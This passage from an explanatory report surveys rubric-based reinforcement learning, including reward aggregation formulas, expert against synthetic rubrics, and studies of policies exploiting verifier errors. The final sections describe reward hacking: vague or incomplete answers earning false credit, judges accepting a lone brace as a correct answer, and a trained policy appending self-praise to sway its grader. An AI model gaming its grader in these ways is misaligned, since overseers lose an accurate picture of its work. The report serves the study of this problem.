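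When Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores so that meeting any criterion added the same amount on average, the rankings got worse. With Mistral-7B as the verifier, the share of groups in which every response was ranked correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling also magnifies the noise on criteria that the verifier can barely judge, so its uncertainty about tone may be a good reason for tone to count less.

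Simple yes-or-no verdicts ranked only 31.4% of groups correctly, though this measure is strict because a single tie between unequal responses makes the whole group wrong. Fan and colleagues' method keeps the confidence scores but limits how far any one criterion can separate two responses. It ranked responses more accurately than the alternatives they tested and produced the best writing score when used as a GRPO reward.

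### What could explain the conflicting results

Task difficulty probably explains much of the difference between Meta and Surge. Before training, Maverick met every criterion on about half of AdvancedIF's dialogues. If a policy succeeds half the time, nearly every group of sixteen responses will contain both successes and failures, which the all-or-nothing reward scores differently. If it succeeds 1% of the time, only about 15% of groups will contain a success.

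Surge and Meta also used different graders. Surge checked its office tasks with programs, so it could give partial credit without a language model's grading errors. Meta used a trained verifier, which may have made partial credit less reliable.

The explanation that the training reward should match the test's scoring rule has mixed support. It fits Meta's average. But HealthBench awards points criterion by criterion, so a weighted sum should have done better there, yet Gunjal and colleagues found that the overall rating did better.

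Training with partial credit can also improve results on a test that requires every criterion to be met. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM 4.6 in a simulated customer-support department, using the fraction of criteria met as the reward. Its pass rate on such a test rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. They didn't train a second model with an all-or-nothing reward, so it's unclear which reward works better.

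A reasonable approach, which none of these experiments tested, would be to give partial credit while complete successes are rare and switch to a stricter reward once they become common.

### When one criterion is vital

Adding up the verdicts lets a response make up for a serious failure with smaller successes. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example with equal weights, in which a response that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

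A weighted sum can also be lenient. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with a dangerous build-up of acid in his blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the problem too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, and their weights under Gunjal and colleagues' scheme add up to 5.3.

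A response that gives an unsafe dose but meets every other criterion would lose 1.0 and keep 81% of the reward. A response that recommends the full 780 and doesn't explain the need for a partial dose or warn about the risk could still get 51%. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* proposes measuring this weakness as "failure score retention", the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others.

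*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested how this weakness affects training by using weighted sums to train Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. On HealthBench, the model's score on each conversation's own criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one response, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

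The researchers then kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how they combined them. They sorted the criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the response met everything in it:

R = Σ Wg × Vg ÷ Σ Wg

Wg is the total weight of group g, and Vg is 1 if the response meets all of that group's criteria and 0 otherwise. Here, meeting a negative criterion means avoiding the fault. The formula gives the weighted share if every criterion is its own group, and the all-or-nothing reward if all the criteria are in one group.

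Grouping recovered about a third of the lost score, and asking for one overall rating recovered nearly 40%. This supports Gunjal and colleagues' finding that an overall rating can work better than a sum. But both scores were still well below the untrained model's 54.1, so how the verdicts were combined was only part of the problem. Also, although physicians had written the criteria, a language model did the scoring.

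A test on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases shows why the sum caused trouble. Adding the name of a specific item to an answer, with no analysis, raised the weighted reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rephrasing an answer changed it.

A more direct solution is a gate, which makes the whole reward depend on the vital criteria. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, uses this formula:

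R = G × Σ wᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

G is 1 if the response meets every mandatory requirement and 0 if it misses any. Under this rule, a response recommending an unsafe bicarbonate dose would get no reward, while safe responses could get different rewards depending on their explanations. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a slightly more lenient gate, which cancels the reward if a response fails one essential criterion outright or meets two only partly.

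With a gate, a single verifier error on a mandatory criterion can remove the entire reward. If there are three such criteria and the verifier makes independent errors on 8% of verdicts, a perfect response would lose its reward about 22% of the time. That is much lower than the 81% for an all-or-nothing reward with twenty criteria, but still a good reason to keep the mandatory list short and use programs to check it where possible. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, gives a penalty score when an agent breaks a strict rule. It uses programs for every check except whether the agent has refused a request, which a language model judges.

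## Does training on rubrics improve models, and do expert-written rubrics do better?

Training on rubrics usually raises a model's scores on new prompts of the same kind and on some outside tests. It is less clear that experts need to write the rubrics. Language models judge responses much more accurately with human rubrics than with rubrics they write themselves. But when Gunjal and colleagues trained models on each kind, the results were about the same.

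Four studies provide much of the evidence on training:

| Study | Model trained | Prompts and rubrics | Verifier in training | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | About 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, synthetic rubrics | GPT-4o-mini | The same model trained on other rewards |
| He and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | Prompts from Surge AI's writers, synthetic rubrics | Maverick, trained to grade | The original model |
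| Mehta and colleagues, ComplexConstraints | Qwen3-4B | About 900 prompts, expert rubrics | GPT-5-mini | The original model |
| Mehta and colleagues, CoreCraft | GLM 4.6 | 1,000 customer-support tasks, expert rubrics | GPT-5-mini | The original model |

Only Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a different kind of reward. The other three studies can show that a whole training procedure helped, but not how much of the gain came from the rubrics, because practice on the same prompts with another sensible reward might have helped too.

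### Rubrics against a single overall rating

The simplest alternative Gunjal and colleagues tried was to have GPT-4o-mini rate each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best policy trained on rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than policies trained on these ratings. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20 points to 26.2 would count as 31%.

The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, may be more trustworthy. The questions there have known answers, so a model can't do well by exploiting a lenient grader, and the researchers averaged ten runs with the answer choices in different orders. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the trained models, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's grading mistakes would have kept that advantage in the test.

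A tougher alternative gave GPT-4o-mini a reference answer to compare with each response. The researchers tested this in a smaller experiment, with about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and another 1,000 for testing:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Synthetic rubrics written without reference answers | 32.0% |
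| Synthetic rubrics written with reference answers | 35.9% |

The best rubrics beat the plain rating by 12 points. Showing the grader a good reference answer produced almost two-thirds of that gain, and turning the answer into a rubric added about 4 points more. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest prompt-specific rubrics did significantly better than ratings with a reference answer, but the difference in this table is 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

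### Meta's results

Training with the all-or-nothing reward raised Maverick's average on AdvancedIF from 51.4% to 58.1%. He et al. found smaller gains on two public tests. The score rose from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, which tests instruction following over long conversations, and from 89.9% to 90.0% on IFEval, where programs check the responses. A model that starts near 90% has little room to improve, though.

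The AdvancedIF result is fairly convincing because the benchmark is large, all three categories improved, and the verifier that graded the model was different from the one used in training. But Surge's writers produced both the training prompts and the test, so the benchmark tests the model on familiar kinds of instruction. The evidence from outside tests is weaker. MultiChallenge has only 273 conversations, so a gain of 2.9 points is about eight conversations.

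### Surge's results

Mehta and colleagues trained a much smaller model, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, with the fraction of criteria met as its reward. On about 100 ComplexConstraints prompts that they had kept out of training, the average share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. The model also improved on two other benchmarks, AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
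| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 22.5% | 34.9% |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| MultiChallenge, remembering instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% |
| MultiChallenge, staying consistent | 33.5% | 44.0% |

Every training prompt was a single message, yet some of the largest gains came in long conversations. Mehta and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or over several messages.

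In one of Surge AI's examples, the user asks for answers of no more than three sentences, then eight messages later asks for complete camera instructions for photographing the Milky Way. The original model writes a five-sentence list, while the trained one fits the instructions into three sentences. In another example, the user mistakenly places the volcano Olympus Mons on Venus, although the model said earlier that it is on Mars. The original model goes along with the mistake, and the trained one corrects it.

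Surge chose examples in which the original model failed all four attempts and the trained model succeeded in all four. These examples illustrate the improvement but don't show how common such changes are.

Surge's own experts wrote AdvancedIF, although Mehta and colleagues call it independently authored. MultiChallenge is therefore the better outside test, and the gain there is large, at 10.1 points. All of these results come from one training run, and Mehta and colleagues advise readers to trust the rough size of the gains more than the exact numbers.

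They also point out that the trained model came within half a point of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a model about 60 times its size, on the held-out prompts. This is less impressive than the difference in size suggests, because the larger model had no ComplexConstraints training, uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, and appears to be the version that answers without reasoning at length first. Reasoning helps with this kind of task. On AdvancedIF, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.4% with full reasoning and 60.9% with very little.

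CoreCraft provides stronger evidence that the benefits can spread. Besides improving on held-out CoreCraft tasks, the GLM 4.6 model that Mehta and colleagues trained in the simulated customer-support department did better on three outside tests:

- τ²-Bench Retail, a test of customer service, from 68.7% to 76.1%
- BFCL Parallel, which tests whether a model can call several software functions at once, from 91.0% to 95.5%
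- Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks in 32 applications, from 18.8% to 25.6%

Toolathlon checks what the model has done in the software, so persuasive writing wouldn't raise the score. Its tasks, such as managing servers and grading coursework, are also very different from customer support. The number of tasks the model completed in all three runs rose from 10 to 19.

However, the training also gave the model a lot of practice with tools in a realistic setting, so the rubrics may account for only part of the gain. Mehta and colleagues left comparisons with simpler rubrics, synthetic tasks and less detailed environments to future work. Surge's later training on office tasks, in which programs checked the criteria, also raised a model's Toolathlon score, by 9.6 points. This suggests that partial credit on realistic tasks can help even without a language model as the verifier.

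### Evidence from researchers who don't sell rubrics

Three of the four studies come from companies that sell rubrics, so results from other groups are especially useful. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on rubrics based on about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The verifier could consult source material that the policy never saw. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a fuller account of the same work, reports that the policy's average grade on held-out questions rose from roughly 2.6 to 7.1 out of 10.

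A language model gave those grades, but the policy also improved on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH and on two versions of GPQA. These tests have known answers and didn't come from the training documents. This supports Gunjal and colleagues' finding that training on rubrics can improve reasoning on questions with no rubric.

Rubrics can also work alongside RLVR. Chen and colleagues describe a study that based rewards on known answers for closed questions and on rubrics for open-ended ones. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone.

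None of the four studies in the opening table include blind ratings by people in their main results. Mehta and colleagues read pairs of responses from before and after the ComplexConstraints training and saw no systematic decline in quality. But they don't report a test in which outside experts compared the responses without knowing which model wrote them. Such a test matters because answers can get worse while their rubric scores rise, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found with medical advice.

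### How much better human rubrics are for judging

The best-known evidence for expert rubrics is *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from City University of Hong Kong, Tencent and other institutions. It collected 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one, so guessing would be right half the time. It then asked language models to choose with no rubric, with a rubric the model wrote itself, and with a human rubric.

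| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |

For each human rubric, two people independently wrote versions from the prompt, without seeing the two responses. A senior reviewer then combined the versions, keeping only what both writers considered essential. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six criteria.

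One prompt in the collection reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human rubric rewards a response that asks for the missing information. The generated rubric rewards a correct calculation, so it favors a response that assumes a rate of 3%. Another user wants a program that converts every possible SQL query to a different system. The human rubric requires the response to say that this isn't realistic, while the generated one checks for particular programming tools the user never mentioned.

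The generated rubrics missed many such unstated requirements. Across five methods, they included between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinations", which seems too harsh because the human rubrics were deliberately short and could have left out reasonable criteria.

The gap was especially large for safety. With one method, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 25.3% of safety pairs when it used its own rubrics and 91.3% when it used human ones, probably because its own rubrics rewarded helpful detail where people wanted a refusal.

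Surge AI cites this research as evidence for buying expert rubrics, and the research does show that models often fail to work out what matters in a difficult prompt. But the gap of about 27 points is probably much larger than it would be on ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs of responses that are hard to judge, including many where the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. This selection also explains why some judges without a rubric did worse than guessing. Most of the generated rubrics also came from fairly simple instructions to a single model, without a reference answer.

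Surge also argues from the research that expert rubrics make training more data-efficient, because adding more synthetic rubrics brought little improvement while adding human ones helped steadily. But the experiment varied only how much rubric material a judge used on each pair, and involved no training. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 85.3% as the number of human criteria increased from two to eight, which mostly shows that a nearly complete rubric works better than a fragment. The experiment doesn't show whether a lab would do better with 1,000 expert prompts or 100,000 synthetic ones.

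### Training on human and synthetic rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested authorship in training. HealthBench already had rubrics by physicians, so they could train one policy on those and others on synthetic rubrics:

| Author of the training rubrics | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 34.8% |
| o3-mini, with reference answers | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o, without reference answers | 34.2% |
| o3-mini, without reference answers | 32.4% |
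| Qwen-7B-Instruct, without reference answers | 31.9% |

The last three rows come from a separate comparison with slightly more training prompts, so small differences between them and the first two rows mean little. Still, the physicians' rubrics did no better than good synthetic ones, despite the clear advantage of coming from the same benchmark as the rubrics used in the test.

This is the most direct evidence against paying for expert rubrics, but it covers only one small policy and one subject. GPT-4o-mini is a fairly weak verifier, and it gave one overall rating after reading the rubric, so it may have ignored details that the physicians considered important. The best synthetic rubrics still depended on experts, since the researchers used reference answers in place of expert guidance, and a lab that has to buy those answers may not save much.

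At Meta, He and colleagues trained Maverick to write rubrics, using thousands of prompts and rubrics from Surge's experts. This raised its F1 score for matching held-back expert rubrics from 0.639 to the 0.790 mentioned earlier. Meta then used the trained model to write the rubrics for its reinforcement learning.

The improvement shows that a model can learn a lot from purchased rubrics and apply it to new prompts. But He and colleagues didn't train policies on rubrics from the original generator or on expert rubrics for the same prompts, so it's unclear how much the better match improved the final model, or whether the experts' rubrics would have improved it further.

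Mehta and colleagues suggest that expert rubrics may be unusually efficient. Their model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF after training on about 900 prompts, while Meta's model, Maverick, gained 6.7. They call the comparison "suggestive rather than controlled", which is fair, because the two studies used different models and training methods. Qwen3-4B also had more room to improve because it started much lower. Training eliminated about 12% of its original failures (8.4 ÷ 71.8) and about 14% of Maverick's (6.7 ÷ 48.6). By that measure, Meta's synthetic rubrics did slightly better.

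### Better synthetic rubrics

Researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several universities have produced one of the largest synthetic collections. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, describe rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general conversation. They generated the rubrics in three stages:

1. A model reads the prompt, a sample response and a set of principles for good rubrics, then drafts criteria.
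2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, produce their own drafts, and a model merges them and removes repetition.
3. A model studies two of the best responses and adds harder criteria for what makes them exceptional.

The final stage might turn "Is the code correct?" into a criterion about unusual inputs and the program's speed. Medical and writing prompts ended up with more than 30 criteria each on average.

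The researchers first trained Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate about 30,000 high-scoring responses, choosing each from six that GPT-5.1 had written. They then used reinforcement learning, with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, training a separate model for each of the five subjects:

| Test | How it is graded | Base model | Alibaba's own finished version | Trained on RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Rubrics and a language model | 22.8 | 46.7 | 69.3 |
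| Arena-Hard V2 | A language model | 5.2 | 21.0 | 74.4 |
| IFEval | Programs | 49.5 | 85.6 | 92.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Known answers | 38.8 | 51.1 | 58.5 |

These are large improvements, including on the two tests that don't need a language model's judgment. Li and colleagues emphasize that their medical model beat GPT-5 on HealthBench, 69.3 to 67.2. But GPT-5 scored 85.7 on GPQA-Diamond and the RubricHub model scored 58.5. The small model has probably become very good at including what earns points on medical rubrics, without acquiring GPT-5's wider knowledge. Li and colleagues had people check 940 of the graders' verdicts, but they didn't test whether patients or doctors would prefer the trained model's advice.

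RubricHub also compares its rubrics directly with Gunjal and colleagues' synthetic ones. With the same medical questions and base model, switching to RubricHub's rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. For science questions, the ResearchQA score rose from 76.7 to 82.5. Newer models wrote RubricHub's criteria and wrote more of them, so the improvement can't be credited to its three-stage method alone. Rubrics from a single simple request to GPT-5.1 led to a HealthBench score of 60.9, and the full method raised this to 66.2. At least on this test, using a stronger model to write the rubrics seems to matter more than using an elaborate procedure.

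Other researchers train models to write rubrics. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, start with pairs of responses and a record of which response in each pair is preferred. One model writes a rubric, and a second model, the judge, uses it to choose between the responses. Both models get a reward of 1 if the choice matches the recorded preference and 0 otherwise. The judge also gets a reward for following the required format.

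Training the rubric writer and the judge at the same time is unstable because each model's training depends on the other, which keeps changing. Xu and colleagues therefore train the judge with the rubric writer fixed, then the writer with the judge fixed, and repeat. On a set of judging benchmarks, their pair of 8-billion-parameter models averaged 74.8, compared with 58.9 for the same kind of model without special training and 70.1 for an earlier pair trained only by imitation. They also report improvements in models trained with the pair's judgments.

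This method doesn't need expert rubrics, but it needs reliable preferences. The reward is also a crude measure of a rubric's quality. With only two responses to choose from, a judge with a useless rubric will be right about half the time, and a rubric that favors longer responses will earn rewards whenever people preferred the longer one.

When expert rubrics are available, learning directly from them may work better. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models often miss the detailed clinical criteria in human rubrics. Supervised training on human examples made generated rubrics more similar to human ones than reinforcement learning did. Showing a model the human rubrics for similar prompts also helped, without further training. However, Gunjal and colleagues' experiment with physicians' rubrics suggests that a rubric's similarity to a human one is only a rough guide to its value in training.

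### Should labs keep buying expert rubrics?

The main argument against large purchases is cost. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees reported, 1,000 expert tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. An expert-written collection the size of RubricHub would cost at least $22 million, and no experiment has shown that it would train a better model. Contractors' secret use of chatbots further weakens the case for buying, since a lab may pay expert prices for rubrics that a model wrote.

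On the other hand, labs still seem to need people to specify what matters in ambiguous, specialized or risky requests. In *RubricBench*, the gap between human and generated rubrics was almost the same for the newest models as for GPT-4o-mini, so better models may not close it soon. A lab also needs a standard that doesn't come from its own models. If one model writes the rubrics for both training and testing, any requirement it omits will be missing from both, and the scores won't reveal the omission.

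The evidence supports buying a moderate number of expert rubrics and using them where they help most. A few thousand can train a model to write rubrics, as Meta did, and the lab can keep others out of training to use as a test. Experts could also review synthetic rubrics for subjects where a missing criterion could be dangerous. For routine prompts, especially those with a good reference answer, synthetic rubrics are probably good enough.

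A better experiment could change this conclusion. Researchers would train the same model on the same prompts with the same strong verifier, using expert rubrics in several runs and the best synthetic rubrics in several others. Experts who hadn't written any of the rubrics would then compare the trained models' answers without knowing which kind of rubric each model was trained on. Surge or Scale could afford to run the experiment, but the result would be more convincing from a lab that buys rubrics, since the lab would save money if the synthetic ones did better.

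## How does a model in training exploit the verifier's errors?

A model in training exploits its verifier's errors when the verifier rewards some responses for meeting criteria they don't meet, and training then makes similar responses more common. In the most detailed experiment so far, most of the criteria that a weak verifier newly marked as met late in training were not actually met. A stronger verifier greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

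### A weak verifier and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, twice on 12,519 medical prompts and twice on 19,806 science prompts. The two runs in each subject differed only in the verifier, which was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). All four runs used synthetic rubrics from RubricHub and GRPO with sixteen responses per prompt. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

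Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the policy answer 300 prompts from outside the training set. The training verifier and the reference panel of three stronger models both scored these answers. The panel had no influence on training. It used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the verifier, so any gap between their scores came from differences in how they judged the answers.

When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, its score kept rising until the end of training or very close to it, but the panel's score did not. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then fell to 36.0% by step 450. In science, it rose from 30.2% to 35.7% by step 250 and then stopped improving. When GPT-OSS-120B was the verifier, its score stayed close to the panel's throughout training.

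The weak verifier therefore taught the policy something useful, at least at first. But someone watching only the training reward would not have noticed when the policy stopped improving, because the reward kept rising steadily long afterward.

### Measuring exploitation

A rising reward can combine real improvement with false credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the verifier marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the checkpoint before. They then calculated the exploitation rate:

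exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the verifier newly credits four criteria, with weights of 5, 4, 2 and 1. All three panel models reject the criteria worth 4 and 1, so the exploitation rate is (4 + 1) ÷ 12, or 42%. If two panel models also reject the criterion worth 5 but the third accepts it, the rate stays at 42%. Under a majority rule, it would be 83%. The unanimous rule is deliberately cautious, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat their results as lower bounds.

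| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, about two-thirds of the policy's new credit was false. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, roughly a fifth of the new credit was false.

Some of the rise under GPT-4o-mini may have occurred without the policy exploiting the verifier more. As a policy learns the criteria it can meet, fewer real gains remain, so false ones make up a larger share of the new credit. But the same should have happened under GPT-OSS-120B, where the rate didn't rise.

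The panel's own mistakes add some uncertainty, and each result comes from a single run, which took about a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. The gap between the verifiers is probably too large for these problems to explain, but the exact percentages could change in a second run.

### Did the policies really get worse?

HealthBench provides a partly separate check, because physicians wrote its rubrics and a different model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the two medical policies on 1,000 of its conversations:

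| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With the weak verifier, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and was lower at every later test. By step 450, the policy had lost about 19% of its gain. The paper's text gives the loss as 25%, which doesn't match the scores the paper lists. With the strong verifier, the policy improved until step 350 and then kept nearly all of its gain.

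The model trained with GPT-4o-mini fell only 1.5 points from its peak and stayed well above the untrained model. At step 200, the cheap verifier had produced 88% of the gain that the expensive one had. This fits fairly well with *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), whose subtitle describes post-training as "robust to erroneous rewards". A weak verifier may be good enough for a short run, but it is hard to know when to stop because the training reward doesn't show when the model starts getting worse.

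Larger policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with GPT-4o-mini on the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The panel scored these policies higher than the 7-billion-parameter one, as expected, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A policy's size may still matter in some cases. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared policies of different sizes trained with language-model judges and found mixed effects. Scale AI's three policies were also much less capable than the leading models of 2026, which might find verifier errors that a small model never would.

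### What false credit looks like

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 false credits from the four main runs. For each, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the verifier and the panel, then wrote one sentence on why the verifier had gone wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three main kinds. The examples below are invented:

| Kind of error | Share | Criterion | What the response contains |
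|---|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names both fever and a stiff neck as warning signs | Only fever |
| The verifier treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | States that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone taking warfarin | Advice to ask a pharmacist before combining warfarin with painkillers |
| The response is on the right topic but doesn't make the required point | 29.4% | Says to take levothyroxine 30 to 60 minutes before breakfast | A remark that the timing of levothyroxine matters |

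The response in each example is reasonable but incomplete, which helps explain why a verifier might accept it. The advice to ask a pharmacist suggests that taking painkillers with warfarin can be dangerous. A patient might not infer what the advice leaves unstated, even if a generous reader might.

The first kind, in which the response met one requirement and missed another, made up 32.9% of all false credits. This is surprising because the grading instructions told every verifier to reject a criterion unless the response met all its parts. One possible reason is that verifiers extended the exception for examples listed after words such as "including" to lists where every item is necessary. But the panel received the same instructions and rejected these responses.

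GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed between subjects or during training. The policies produced more and more of the incomplete and vague answers that verifiers already tended to accept, so they don't seem to have discovered a new trick late in training.

The percentages are less certain than their decimal places make them look, because the categories overlap and language models did all the sorting. For example, a missing explanation could count as a missing part or as something the verifier inferred.

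### Why tests before training overstate reliability

In the test before training, 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts gave false credit, which sounds far better than an exploitation rate of 39% or 65%.

Part of the difference is arithmetic. The untrained policy earned only about 25% of the available points in medicine by the panel's judgment, so most criteria were unmet. Suppose that responses meet 25 of 100 criteria. At its measured error rates, GPT-4o-mini would correctly credit about 18 of those 25 and wrongly credit about 10 of the others. It would therefore mark 28 criteria as met, and more than a third of those credits would be false. The same calculation with unrounded figures can be compared with what happened in training:

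| Verifier and subject | False share of credits expected from the earlier test | Exploitation rate in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 37% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 43% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 18% | 15% to 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 17% | 19% to 28% |

The comparison is rough because the earlier test counted all criteria equally and used the panel's majority vote, while the exploitation rate weights them, counts only new credits and requires all three panel models to reject them. Still, in medicine, the test predicts the strong verifier's performance quite well. It also predicts the weak verifier's initial performance there, but not how much worse it gets.

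The verifier becomes less accurate because training changes the policy's responses. Imagine 100 responses that all fail to say when a patient should go to the emergency room. Four of them include the sentence "Watch for any worrying changes", which the verifier accepts as meeting the criterion, so it is right about the other 96. But those four receive higher rewards than otherwise equal responses, so training makes the sentence more common. If it comes to appear in 80 of every 100 such responses, the same verifier will be right about only 20.

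*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports a large shift of this sort outside rubric training. A verifier without reference answers identified 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. According to the review, tests on a fixed set of responses may understate exploitable errors, but nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning. Scale AI came close to measuring it for rubrics, but used a panel of models in place of known answers.

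An error can affect training only if the policy sometimes writes responses that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with language models that judged answers to mathematics problems. Some of these judges accept nonsense, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. The researchers predicted that a policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest "exposure":

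exposure = how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Suppose a policy writes one useless phrase in 2% of its answers, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. It writes another in 0.5% of its answers, and the judge accepts that one 90% of the time. With 256 answers per training step, the first phrase earns about three false rewards per step and the second about one. The policy should exploit the first phrase sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears.

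The prediction held up well. In all 12 runs of the main experiment that led to exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure came first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Overall accuracy was an even worse guide. One judge was 97.9% accurate and another 93.3%, but on hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%.

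Exploitation also happened only on hard problems, and GRPO helps explain this. If one answer in a group of eight earns a false reward and the other seven earn nothing, its advantage is about +2.65. If six of the others earn the reward by being correct, its advantage is only about +0.38. The same should be true of a rubric criterion that the policy can rarely meet, because false credit may then be the main difference between the responses' scores.

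Lyu and colleagues had to plant the useless patterns in the policy before reinforcement learning because it almost never wrote them otherwise. Only 19 of 174,760 answers contained one, and policies without planted patterns exploited nothing within 300 steps. Rubric verifiers are probably easier to start exploiting, because incomplete and vague answers are common in ordinary writing and a policy can get false credit for them immediately.

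### When responses praise themselves

Some exploitation is much easier to see. For example, the model Meta was training added claims of success to its responses. The verifier reads the whole response, so these claims can influence its verdict.

To stop this, He and colleagues added their two extra criteria, against odd additions and unfinished endings. Their example is a teacher's request for five number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The policy trained with the extra criteria wrote five jokes and stopped. The one trained without them followed every joke with a note on which requirements it met. It then added a statement that all the jokes met the requirements, revised one of them and repeated the whole set several times. The response printed in the paper breaks off in the middle of another copy. Such repetition probably explains why Meta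 needed a criterion about unfinished endings.

The quality of the verifier also mattered. Another user wanted an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points. With the original Llama 4 Maverick as the verifier, the policy wrote an invitation, miscounted its exclamation points and then rewrote the invitation repeatedly. With Meta's specially trained verifier, the policy wrote one tidy invitation.

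However, the tidy invitation has ten exclamation points and puts "DRAGONS" in capitals in the first paragraph, where the user had asked for normal spelling. Training with the better verifier seems to have stopped the rambling but not to have improved the policy's ability to count exclamation points.

He and colleagues report that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. Their evidence is a few sample responses, with no count of how often self-praise appeared before and after they added the criteria. The approach is still sensible, because a verifier can detect a boast more easily than it can check whether the boast is true. Its main weakness is that developers have to notice a trick before they can write a criterion against it.

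### Planting a bias on purpose

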